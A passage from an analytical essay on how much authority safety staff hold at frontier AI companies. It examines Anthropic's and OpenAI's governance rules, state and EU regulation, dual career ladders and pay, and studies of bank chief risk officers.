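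An officer can therefore object on wider grounds than before, since any serious risk now counts, but on most of them she can offer only her judgement, which the chief executive is free to dispute. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, much of her information has gone from hard to soft. An officer with good judgement may do better under the new rules if the old ones required the wrong safeguards, but a timid officer has lost a rule she could cite when objecting.

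The 2025 policy had the chief executive and the officer inform the board and the Trust before a deployment, but they now do so promptly after approving a Risk Report. In April 2026 Anthropic also spelled out that it may pause even when the policy does not require it, which Anthropic (2026) says clarifies what was already true. The company used that option in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

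In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed internal access to its full Risk Report. Before then, all staff with regular clearance were to receive it. Now at least 200 employees do, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. The change makes it harder for a safety researcher who gets the redacted version to challenge a conclusion that depends on the redacted parts.

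### When Anthropic's board and Trust have a vote

In most cases the board and the Trust learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They have to approve a Risk Report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. A second opinion is sensible here because every company in a race can make that argument at the same time. But the people who draft the report have some control over whether the rule applies. If they base the case mainly on the strength of Anthropic's own safeguards, the chief executive and the officer can approve it alone.

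The Trust consists of people with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic describes its role as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. The Trust's main power is indirect, through electing a majority of the board, but in autumn 2026 it was not using all of that power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the Trust could fill four of the board's seven seats in October, and that one of those four was vacant. The Trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and shareholders had chosen the other three, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. If the six split evenly, the chief executive had the deciding vote.

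Amodei and two allies could therefore have won a board vote on a marginal-risk report. They would still have needed the Trust's separate approval, which makes that approval more important than the board's.

Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public would change the balance of power again. Under the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, the Trust keeps its right to elect and remove a majority of directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the Trust is better placed to judge whether the company followed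 a sound process than whether an evaluator has interpreted her result correctly.

The Trust can make up for this by demanding an external review of a Risk Report, a right it has had since April 2026. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The reviewers see nearly everything and may publish their disagreements, as long as they protect confidential details.

The reviewers' comments may come too late to affect the decision they are reviewing. Suppose the chief executive and the officer approve a report and send it to the board and the Trust on 1 March. Anthropic then has a week to give it to the reviewers and asks them to comment within 30 days, so their views could appear as late as 7 April. Anthropic aims to have the report reviewed before the board and the Trust consider it, but does not yet require this.

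A review is compulsory only if two conditions hold. The public version of the report must leave out so much that a reader could not properly judge the risk, and the report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that the first condition holds. The second condition became contentious in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

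Both statements can be true, so one could argue that Anthropic has crossed the threshold but does not yet have a model that counts as highly capable, which would leave the review optional. The officer is responsible for settling this question of interpretation, but the Trust could request a review either way.

### Heads of safety and their managers

None of the six companies states in its framework who its head of safety reports to, so outsiders can't tell whether that manager is also responsible for launch dates.

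OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names two senior safety posts but defines little of their authority. In May 2026, it listed the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to the framework, but it did not specify whom they report to, give them a vote on releases or protect them from removal. OpenAI's leadership could therefore divide the Preparedness team's work by subject without amending the framework. That division is the undisputed part of the change that Constantin describes.

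A framework could close the gap in a sentence or two, for instance by stating who manages the head of safety and requiring regular private meetings between the head of safety and a board committee. Anthropic has partly closed it for one kind of dispute by requiring that at least one board member receive any employee complaint concerning the Responsible Scaling Officer. This rule doesn't make the officer more independent of the chief executive.

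### What SaferAI's scores measure

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, made the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. They scored each of the twelve texts on 65 weighted criteria and gave supporting quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so that others could check their judgement.

On governance, the median score among the twelve companies was 20% and the highest was 49%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each point would have scored 75%. The gap between that score and the median was wider for governance than for any other part of risk management. This suggests that many of the better rules a typical company lacks are already in place at a competitor.

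The scores were lowest on the criteria that bear most directly on safety staff. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal audit.

Ten of the same twelve companies had earned at least half marks for rules on whether to proceed or stop. Companies were evidently more willing to describe how they would decide than to name an independent person who would take part. Without such a person, a stopping rule is easy to get around, because whoever wants to go ahead also decides whether the conditions for stopping have arisen. Many of the rules were worded loosely enough to allow this. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as drastic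 as pausing development.

The scores are limited evidence about authority. They reflect whether a commitment was present in the text, not how good it was, so a decoupled company, in Meyer and Rowan's sense, could score well. Some differences between companies' scores also result from how the researchers interpreted vague wording.

The policies have also changed since the study was published in December 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, and OpenAI published its second framework five months after the study. Anthropic's 75% therefore applies to a policy that is no longer in force. The post still exists, but a new assessment would be needed to determine whether the looser standards around it would lower the company's other marks.

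### What the law requires inside the company

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they review risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance practices ensure that this happens. The law does not create any posts, and a company could comply either by giving its head of safety a veto or by describing a committee that advises the chief executive.

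SB 53 may even discourage companies from giving their head of safety a right of approval. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. If the framework says the head of safety must approve every release, launching without her approval is a plain violation, while a promise that leadership will consider her advice is hard to break. Anthropic, for example, puts its officer's right of approval in what it calls a voluntary framework and deals with SB 53's requirements in separate documents.

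The maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in roughly every eight minutes, based on Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that quotes the broken promise, would probably worry the company more.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's new law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed a rule to consult its head of safety, but only if the company has such a rule.

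The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more demanding. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assigning four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: overseeing how the company handles them, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving independent assurance that it is adequate. This structure is close to the three lines model, with the board above it. Signatories also commit to giving the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

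The Code's commitment on risk culture is the most relevant to safety researchers. Signatories agree to let staff challenge decisions about severe risks, and to give those who assess the risks enough independence and suitable incentives to reach an unbiased view. No American law discussed here goes as far, but the wording is loose. "Enough independence" might mean a separate reporting line to the board, or only a manager's promise not to interfere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

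OpenAI's response shows how a company can formally meet such duties without changing who decides on a launch. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns oversight for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in Europe and is legally responsible for them there. But OpenAI does not state whether these directors can stop a release that the parent company's leadership has approved. The European Commission can ask, because it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

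The most immediate deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to the Trump administration that several companies signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

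Most of these companies already employ safety staff, so the first promise will change little unless it comes with rules on what the teams may do. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the teams must exist. If the standards require the teams to report to the board or let them delay a launch, some companies may have to reorganise the teams they have just set up.

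## Promotion tracks and pay

Safety staff who have no vote on a release may still be hard to ignore if their colleagues regard them as senior. Engineering firms have long tried to give specialists this standing through dual ladders, which let them be promoted without becoming managers. Research on those firms suggests that a high technical rank often brings more freedom but little say in what the company does.

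### Why firms built a second ladder

Most companies give their highest rewards to managers, so good engineers used to take management jobs they didn't want. A firm could then lose a skilled engineer and gain a poor manager, as Katz, Tushman and Allen explain in *Exploring the Dynamics of Dual Ladders* (1990). By about 1950 some firms had begun to offer specialists a second promotion track.

A manager who is promoted usually gets more subordinates and can put them to work on whatever she needs. A specialist who is promoted gets more freedom to choose her own work, but Katz and colleagues note that this often comes "at the expense of organizational influence and power". The freedom can reduce her influence further if she picks projects that matter little to the business, because managers then have less reason to consult her. An AI company could put a senior alignment researcher in this position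 by giving her a large computing budget and no part in launches.

Some firms intended the technical ladder to carry authority. According to *Repairing a Dual-Ladder CD Program* (Mainiero and Upham, 1986), most ladders originally offered specialists a say over projects, along with bonuses and sabbaticals. Over time, firms cut back many of these rewards, and managers often kept the power to make decisions. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened, but it describes one biotechnology company, GlobalTech, where technical staff told an interviewer that management was "the only way to go".

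Firms also came to use the technical ladder for failed managers and for able specialists they considered undiplomatic. A safety researcher who keeps raising unwelcome objections could easily get that reputation, and a company could use an impressive technical title to move her politely out of the meetings where she raises them. Delay's *Dual Ladder Delusion* (2006) quotes the management researchers Thomas Allen and Ralph Katz, who complain that the ladder often ends up rewarding loyalty to the organisation over technical contribution. If AI companies promoted safety staff on that basis, the most senior ones would be among the least likely to oppose a launch.

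### What engineers wanted from their careers

Allen and Katz (1985), in *The dual ladder*, asked whether specialists wanted this kind of promotion. They surveyed nearly 1,500 engineers and scientists in nine American organisations, who each rated three possible careers from 1 to 7: rising on the technical ladder, rising on the management ladder, or working on the most challenging and exciting projects "irrespective of promotion".

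In Delay's larger sample of 2,157, which includes managers, 45.8% of respondents chose interesting projects first, 32.6% chose management and 21.6% chose the technical ladder, which firms had designed to reward specialists. Teaching slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare show almost the same split for ten organisations, at 48%, 32% and 20%.

Older respondents were much more likely to prefer interesting projects. That might have reflected a difference between generations, so Allen and Katz (1991), in *The treble ladder revisited*, asked 84 of the original respondents the same question nine years later. Their answers had moved in the direction expected from the first survey, which suggests that people's preferences change as they age. But this group was a small part of the original sample.

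The preference for projects has at least two plausible explanations. Engineers may enjoy the work more as they get better at it. Or they may have watched colleagues climb the technical ladder and gain little, and decided that a good project was the best reward on offer. If the second explanation is right, a technical ladder with real power might have been more popular. The survey can't settle this, because a say in the organisation's decisions was not one of its three options.

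Safety researchers would probably value such a say more than most engineers do, since many of them chose the field because they worry about what AI companies might release. Education may also matter. In *Age, education and the technical ladder*, Allen and Katz (1992) studied some 2,500 staff in 11 organisations and found that career preferences changed with age very differently for people with PhDs than for people without them. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have a PhD, according to the company's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*.

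If safety researchers resemble the engineers in the survey, their managers can easily keep them content by letting them do the research they like, without giving them authority. Managers could also pressure a persistent objector by moving her to a dull project, without changing her rank or pay.

### Gatekeepers and the people who worked for them

Katz, Tushman and Allen studied the 345 technical staff of one large research and engineering facility to learn who rises on each ladder. The engineers worked on 61 projects, each under a single supervisor. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, they listed everyone they had discussed their work with.

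The researchers used these lists to identify "gatekeepers", people who are well connected both inside and outside the organisation and so bring in technical knowledge from elsewhere. Gatekeepers had to be in the top fifth both for contact within the department and for contact with outside professionals. Fifteen of the 61 supervisors met both conditions. Five years later the researchers returned to see who had been promoted.

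| Engineers' supervisor | Rose into management | Rose on the technical ladder |
|---|---|---|
| A gatekeeper | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 1 of 28 (about 4%) |
| Not a gatekeeper | 7 of 46 (15.2%) | 17 of 121 (about 14%) |

The two columns have different totals because the researchers compared engineers aged 27 to 35 for management and 27 to 45 for the technical ladder, the ages at which most promotions of each kind occurred.

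Engineers in development and technical support who worked for a gatekeeper had about four times as much contact with their department's manager as those who didn't. In technical support, they spoke with the manager 10.9 times a month, compared with 2.7 for the others. That contact may have helped them become managers. The facility may also have given gatekeepers its most promising engineers to begin with.

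All but one of the gatekeepers rose on the management ladder. The technical ladder therefore held few of the people with the best contacts, and Katz and colleagues doubt that the two tracks can share power fairly under those conditions. Isolation also seemed to pass from supervisors to their engineers. Supervisors who rose on the technical ladder tend to be less well connected, according to earlier research, and 10 of the 24 engineers who worked for such supervisors followed them onto it.

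An AI company would not necessarily lose anything if its best-connected safety researcher became a manager. If she became head of safety, the safety staff would still benefit from her contacts, and she would also have subordinates and a budget. The staff would lose that benefit if she left to manage a product team, as an ambitious person might if that led to faster promotion.

The study also hints that talking with other departments may help specialists stay useful. Senior managers at the facility rated the current technical performance of 18 engineers who had risen on the technical ladder. Engineers who had talked more with departments such as marketing and manufacturing five years earlier got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.66, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). No other measure of communication predicted performance.

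With only 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85. Managers may also have given higher marks to engineers whose names they kept hearing. Good technical performance also isn't the same as influence over a decision. Still, the result fits the worry about specialists who have freedom but few contacts. An evaluator who knows the product team can learn of a planned launch early enough to test for the right dangers, though she may also start to see the launch date as the team does.

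The promotion figures are fragile too. If one of the gatekeepers' seven engineers had missed promotion to management, the gap between the two groups would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Almost 37% of the original participants had left within the five years, and the analysis covers only those who stayed. *The Influence of Supervisory Promotion and Network Location on Subordinate Careers* (Katz, Tushman and Allen, 1995), the later journal version of the work, reached similar conclusions. But all of the work concerns one facility, and the researchers warned that their results might be peculiar to it.

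### Newer evidence, including from software firms

A much larger study suggests that the pay gap has lasted. Nicola Bianchi and three other economists analysed personnel records from 43 medium-sized and large firms in manufacturing, technology, finance and healthcare. They counted anyone with at least one direct report as a manager and everyone else as an "individual contributor". *The Costly Gap Between Two Career Ladders* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) reports that individual contributors earned less than managers in every firm and at every level. The difference was about 32% at the bottom and about 63% at the top.

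Only about 0.5% of individual contributors moved into management in a given month, or roughly 6% a year, and those moves came with a pay rise of about 28%. The study is only loose evidence about dual ladders, since its definition of an individual contributor includes junior clerks as well as chief scientists without a team. It also measured pay and promotion, not decision authority. But it shows that firms in general don't pay experts and managers equally.

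Managers at technology firms tended to solve problems alongside their staff, and firms with such managers paid individual contributors more. A manager who still does technical work can recognise safety staff's sound objections, but he is also more confident in his own view. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an expert's proposals prevail less often when her boss knows the subject well.

Google's practice in the 2010s shows that technical staff can hold formal authority. *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) describes separate tracks that let engineers reach the highest levels without managing anyone. Each project had a tech lead, more often an engineer than a manager, who had the final say on its technical decisions. That authority came with the post, so a long-serving engineer who led no project would not have had it. It covered how to build a product, so an evaluator with equivalent rights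 at an AI company could decide how to test a model and still have no say over whether to release it.

People in other departments also need to understand technical ranks. On IRI's *Community Forum*, where managers of industrial research swap advice, one contributor recommended that the firm's business units have a similar career structure or, failing that, some way to tell how senior a researcher is. At an AI company, the head of a product team might not know whether the evaluator who objects to his launch is a new recruit or one of the company's best judges of risk.

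### Titles and levels at AI companies

Some AI companies give their technical staff the same title, which makes it harder to tell who is senior. In July 2025, Anthropic told applicants on its careers page, *Join the team*, that all research and engineering hires were called "Member of Technical Staff". By November 2026 it had removed that sentence, but the page still promised engineers as much input into the company's direction as anyone else. In the blog post *Anthropic's Member of Technical Staff (MTS) Title Explained*, Lasn guesses that the shared title makes it harder for competitors to identify senior people to recruit. Anthropic had not explained the title when he wrote the post.

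People with the same title can hold different levels. Anthropic's job notice *Staff Infrastructure Engineer, Pre-training* asks for a "Staff level" engineer, a senior rank at many software firms. *What Is a Member of Technical Staff (MTS)?*, by the recruitment company Simplify, reports that base salaries at Anthropic depend on level. It also names prominent people who joined without taking a management job: the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy arrived as an individual contributor in May 2026, and Peter Bailis left his post as chief technology officer of the software company Workday to do engineering work on reinforcement learning.

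Such moves suggest that a plain title at an AI company carries more prestige than "Senior Researcher" did at an engineering firm in the 1980s. But neither Karpathy nor Bailis joined as safety staff, and Karpathy went to work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. People will listen to a famous model-builder whatever his title. A less famous evaluator might benefit from a title that shows how senior she is, or from a flat structure that lets her message an executive without going through three managers.

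Outsiders know almost nothing about how the companies decide promotions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish its criteria, the number of safety staff at each level, or how quickly they rise compared with people who build models. The most revealing evidence would be how an evaluator who delayed a profitable launch fares at her next review, because other evaluators will notice if her manager counts the delay against her.

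### Do safety researchers become executives?

The few careers that are public give mixed evidence. Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers were co-founders of the company, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind co-founded DeepMind, so their careers are weak evidence of how far an employee can rise through safety work. Saachi Jain, who heads safety at OpenAI, is a more useful example because she is not a founder, but her position doesn't show how much say she has over a launch.

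OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a vacancy for Head of Preparedness, a senior safety position, in December 2025 and warned that it would be "a stressful job", Fortune (2025) reported. An earlier head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, had moved to a new role in July 2024, according to the news article *Sam Altman says OpenAI's latest job opening pays over half a million*.

OpenAI's job notice *Head of Preparedness* places the post in the Safety Systems department and describes the team as small. The new head would lead the company's dangerous-capability tests, coordinate its safeguards, and make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions". The notice describes influence over launches rather than formal authority. It includes no right to block a launch or take a disagreement to the board, although the company might have agreed such terms privately.

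The manager would also guide how the tests were interpreted, so she might be judging her own team's safeguards. OpenAI wanted someone who could ship "high-quality work on tight timelines". That is a reasonable requirement for any manager, but it makes it more awkward to ask for extra time.

OpenAI divided its Preparedness work by subject about eight months after Altman advertised the Preparedness job, even though the post was well paid and had an impressive title.

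### Pay and equity

Safety staff at the leading AI companies earn about as much as other technical staff, judging by job notices. OpenAI has offered $295,000 to $500,000 a year for an alignment researcher and $380,000 to $500,000 for a researcher who trains and tests AI agents for safety. Base pay for its Head of Preparedness was $555,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) lists a range of $350,000 to $500,000. For comparison, the job board Jobera lists a senior software engineering post at Anthropic at $405,000 to $485,000.

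These figures leave out equity (shares or rights to shares in the company), which may be worth more than the salary. The notices don't include the amount of equity, so they can't show whether safety staff get as much of it as the people who build the models.

Equity ties safety researchers' wealth to the company's commercial success, and so do some other parts of their pay. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) offers eligible staff performance-related bonuses on top of equity. For the Head of Preparedness, OpenAI reserved the right to change base pay in response to "team or company results". Andrew Hopkins would object to all of this, since he wants safety specialists to receive no bonuses based on production or profit. But OpenAI doesn't explain in the job notices how it measures a safety researcher's performance. A bonus would encourage researchers to look for dangers if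 it rewarded finding them, but discourage them if it rewarded launching on time.

A safety researcher who objects to a launch probably puts more of her equity at risk by endangering her job than by lowering the share price. A hypothetical researcher might have $2 million in shares that she will receive only if she stays. If her objection delayed the launch by three weeks and lowered the company's value by 1%, she would lose $20,000 on paper. If it annoyed her chief executive and she lost her job, she could lose the whole $2 million, a hundred times as much.

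Equity also gives a safety researcher some reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the company, because her shares would lose their value. That incentive is weaker for harms that fall mainly on people outside the company. Once she has shares she can sell, she may also be rich enough to resign whenever she likes, which would make her harder to intimidate than an engineer who depends on the job for a mortgage and a pension.

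Anthropic tells applicants that it offers to match the equity its employees donate to charity, up to 25% of their grant. A researcher who donates her shares gains less personally when the price rises, but she may still care about the price because a higher one means more money for the charity.

### Bargaining power

Other companies want to hire safety researchers with rare skills, an advantage that a rank on a technical ladder doesn't provide. Scarcity can change how an employer treats specialists. Princeton University faced such strong demand for research software engineers, who write code for scientific projects, that it set out to at least double the group. It then had to work out a career structure for them, as Cosden, Holtz and Bretheim describe in *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder* (2026).

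AI companies have more reason than a university does to keep their specialists happy. They compete with each other for the same people, and their published frameworks commit them to tests that they need staff to run. Several have also promised the White House that they will have internal safety teams. An engineer at the facility that Katz and colleagues studied was probably easier to replace, and few people outside it would have noticed if she had left.

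Being able to leave doesn't guarantee influence, though. More than a third of the facility's engineers left within five years, some presumably for better jobs, and the technical ladder remained the less powerful one. Influence depends on how much the company would lose, and how soon. If the researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests quits a week before launch, the company may have trouble finishing the product. But the launch may become easier if an evaluator quits after reporting a bad result, unless company rules require her to sign something first. The safety staff most likely to report bad news may therefore have the least leverage when they do.

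Safety researchers may also be reluctant to use the leverage they have. Someone who joined a company because she thought it more careful than its rivals will hesitate to leave for one of them, and her chief executive may know that. If she does bargain, she may prefer to ask for more computing power or a bigger team, which an executive can grant more easily than a veto.

AI safety researchers probably have considerably more bargaining power than the engineers in the older studies, but the public evidence for it is in their salaries, not in any right over releases. The best time to ask for such a right would be before accepting a job. A candidate for Head of Preparedness could have offered to take less than $555,000 in return for a written right to take disagreements to the board's safety committee. If anyone has reached such an agreement with an AI company, neither side has made it public.

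## Statistical studies of risk officers in banks

Nobody has yet measured whether giving safety staff higher rank or pay changes what an AI company releases. Banks are easier to study. Most large ones have a chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the bank, from home loans to currency trading. The job is much the same everywhere, but its standing varies widely. At some banks the risk officer is one of the five best-paid people, while at others she isn't an executive. Listed banks also have a share price, so researchers can measure how far each bank's shares fell on its worst days.

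### The Risk Management Index

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built a score for the strength of a bank's risk staff. The Journal of Finance published the study in 2013. They began with the 100 largest US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) and kept the 72 with listed shares, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. From company filings for 1994 to 2009, they recorded six things about each bank in each year:

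- whether it had a chief risk officer or someone with an equivalent job
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

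They combined these into a Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, which weights the items so that a single score captures as much of their variation as possible. This meant they did not have to decide how much an executive title should count compared with a busy committee.

Banks adopted the post faster than they raised its status. The share of the banks with a risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, but in 2009 the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them. Just before the financial crisis, JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 on the index and Citigroup scored 0.48. The average across all banks and years was about 0.60.

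The index contains little about formal authority. It doesn't cover whether the risk officer could veto a trade, whom she reported to or who could dismiss her. Ellul and Yerramilli recorded whether the managers' main risk committee reported to the board or to the chief executive. They left this out of the main index because many banks didn't disclose it, but an alternative index that included it gave similar results. Some of the pay figures are estimates. Companies have to disclose pay only for their top five executives, so the researchers assumed that a lower-paid risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth executive.

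### Fewer very bad days

Banks make money by taking risks, so Ellul and Yerramilli looked at banks' largest losses. They measured "tail risk" as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, which is 12 or 13 days a year. This averaged 4.7% across the sample.

They then estimated an equation of this form:

Tail risk this year = constant + β × last year's index + the effects of size, profits, loans and other characteristics

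A negative β means that banks with stronger risk functions had smaller losses on bad days. In the basic version, β was −0.009. A typical difference between banks on the index (one standard deviation) was 0.28, so a bank scoring that much higher would have tail risk about 0.0025 lower. Its average loss on a bad day would be roughly 4.45% instead of 4.7%, a reduction of 5.4%. When the researchers compared each bank only with itself in other years, the reduction was 13.2%, to about 4.1%.

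These results depend on the adjustments. Without them, the index and tail risk were almost uncorrelated over the whole period (−0.03). Large banks tended to have both stronger risk functions and higher tail risk, which would hide any benefit.

The link was easier to see in the crisis. Banks one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Banks with higher scores also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns, but in ordinary years their share returns were no better than other banks'.

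### Cause or culture

A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, without the officer causing the caution. A bank planning to take more risks might instead hire a strong officer to manage them, which would make risk officers look less useful than they are.

The Russian financial crisis of 1998 offered a way to tell which pattern was more common. After the crisis, the risk functions of the banks that suffered most still scored lower than other banks', and their scores rose no faster. Their scores should have risen the most if banks strengthened their risk functions in response to danger. The result suggests instead that some banks had a lasting preference for taking risks.

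Comparing a bank with itself over time controls for any part of its culture that stays constant, but the bank may also become more cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for something that would affect a bank's risk only through its index. They used the amount by which other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. Banks whose peers had made large improvements tended to have a higher index in later years, and the part of the index predicted by those improvements was still associated with lower tail risk.

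That result was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Banks of similar size may also face similar rules and markets, which could affect their later risk in other ways. Another method, which allowed past risk to influence both current risk and the index, implied that a one-standard-deviation rise in the index would cut average tail risk by more than half. That is hard to believe next to 5% or 13%. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole pattern.

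It is also unclear whether the risk officer made the difference. When the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight were measured separately, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with better board oversight. Over the longer period, the officer's relative pay was related to tail risk in comparisons between banks, but neither measure had a significant effect when each bank was compared with itself over time.

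The findings also became more modest between drafts. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) had issued a working paper under the same title, with several differences:

| | 2010 working paper | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 74 | 72 |
| Years the index covers | 1999–2007 | 1994–2009 |
| Items in the index | Five, without the existence of a risk officer | Six |
| Days used for tail risk | The stock market's worst days | The bank's own worst days |
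| Fall in tail risk for a one-standard-deviation rise in the index | 0.62 standard deviations | About 0.19 standard deviations |
| Mortgage securities and derivatives trading in the crisis | Lower at banks with high scores | No significant link after a fuller adjustment for size |

Both effect sizes come from comparing each bank with itself over time. The different measures of tail risk may explain some of the gap between them, but quoting the 2010 figure probably overstates the case for risk officers.

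### When a risk officer goes with more risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied how 157 large American banks used derivatives from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a bond or an exchange rate. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated options, but no more likely to use traditional kinds such as futures.

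Many banks had created the post to satisfy regulators. After accounting scandals such as Enron's, new laws required companies to manage risk better, and chief executives promoted risk experts to show that they were complying. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict that such appointments changed little, but Pernell and her colleagues argue that the appointments made things worse, for two reasons.

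One explanation is the officers' own agenda. Risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, when disaster seemed unlikely, so they began to present themselves as able to help banks earn more. In Pernell's account for Newswise (2017), they came to see a bank's margin for error as a waste of shareholders' money, and derivatives as a way to raise risk to the limit the rules allowed. A bank could therefore give its risk officer real power and end up taking more risk, because the officer recommended it.

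The other reason is what Pernell and colleagues call "organizational licensing", an idea drawn from research on moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. Once a bank had appointed a risk officer, managers on its trading desks may have policed their own behaviour less, because risk now seemed to be someone else's job. This could happen even if the officer was cautious and competent. The bank would become safer only if she prevented more risk than the traders added by being less careful.

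Pernell and colleagues also expected chief executives to influence the outcome, favouring the new derivatives when their pay rewarded risk-taking and opposing them when they held large stakes in the bank that they couldn't easily sell.

The timing of the appointments is weaker evidence than it may seem. JPMorgan promoted a risk officer in 2002, and its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold by 2008, but that market was growing quickly anyway. Banks may also have hired risk officers because they already planned to trade more derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli's data show some sign of this, since banks with larger derivatives trading operations had higher scores, although the link faded when they compared banks of similar size. Many Canadian banks also appointed risk officers before the crisis, but they got into much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wonders whether Canadian officers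 had a different agenda, or whether chief executives and investors there kept them under better control.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies mostly measure different things. Pernell and colleagues examined what happened at banks that had a risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli's results for the crisis come mainly from differences in the officer's rank and pay and in board committees, because about 96% of the banks in their sample had a risk officer by 2006. Creating the post might encourage traders to relax, but an officer with more standing might restrain them.

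The studies also measure different outcomes. A bank can hold derivatives without losing money on them, and some derivatives protect it against losses. JPMorgan, Pernell's example of a bank whose credit derivatives grew rapidly, had one of the highest scores on the index before the crisis. A strong risk officer might let a bank trade heavily while steering it away from the worst contracts.

Still, this doesn't fully reconcile them. Pernell thinks the trouble came partly from making risk experts executives and giving them more power, but executive rank raises a bank's score on the index. If she is right about the officers' agenda, a higher rank would help only when the officer wants less risk.

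### Reporting to the board, and a test by law

There is little evidence on the effect of the officer's reporting line. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid. That study found that bank shares earned higher returns in 2007 and 2008 if the risk officer reported to the board. Having a risk committee made no difference. This gives some support to Hopkins's view that safety specialists need to be able to bypass the managers they may have to oppose. But Hopkins would have them report to the chief executive, and share returns don't measure how often an officer changed a decision. A board that wants to hear directly from its risk officer may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain the higher returns.

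Balasubramanyan and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether having a chief risk officer reduces risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks therefore created the post because the law required it, not because they had become more cautious.

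The researchers followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared changes in risk at banks that the law had forced to add a risk committee or a risk officer with changes at banks that already complied. They also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither method showed that a committee or an officer reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence that appointing an officer *increased* it. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but these two requirements didn't appear to be the reason.

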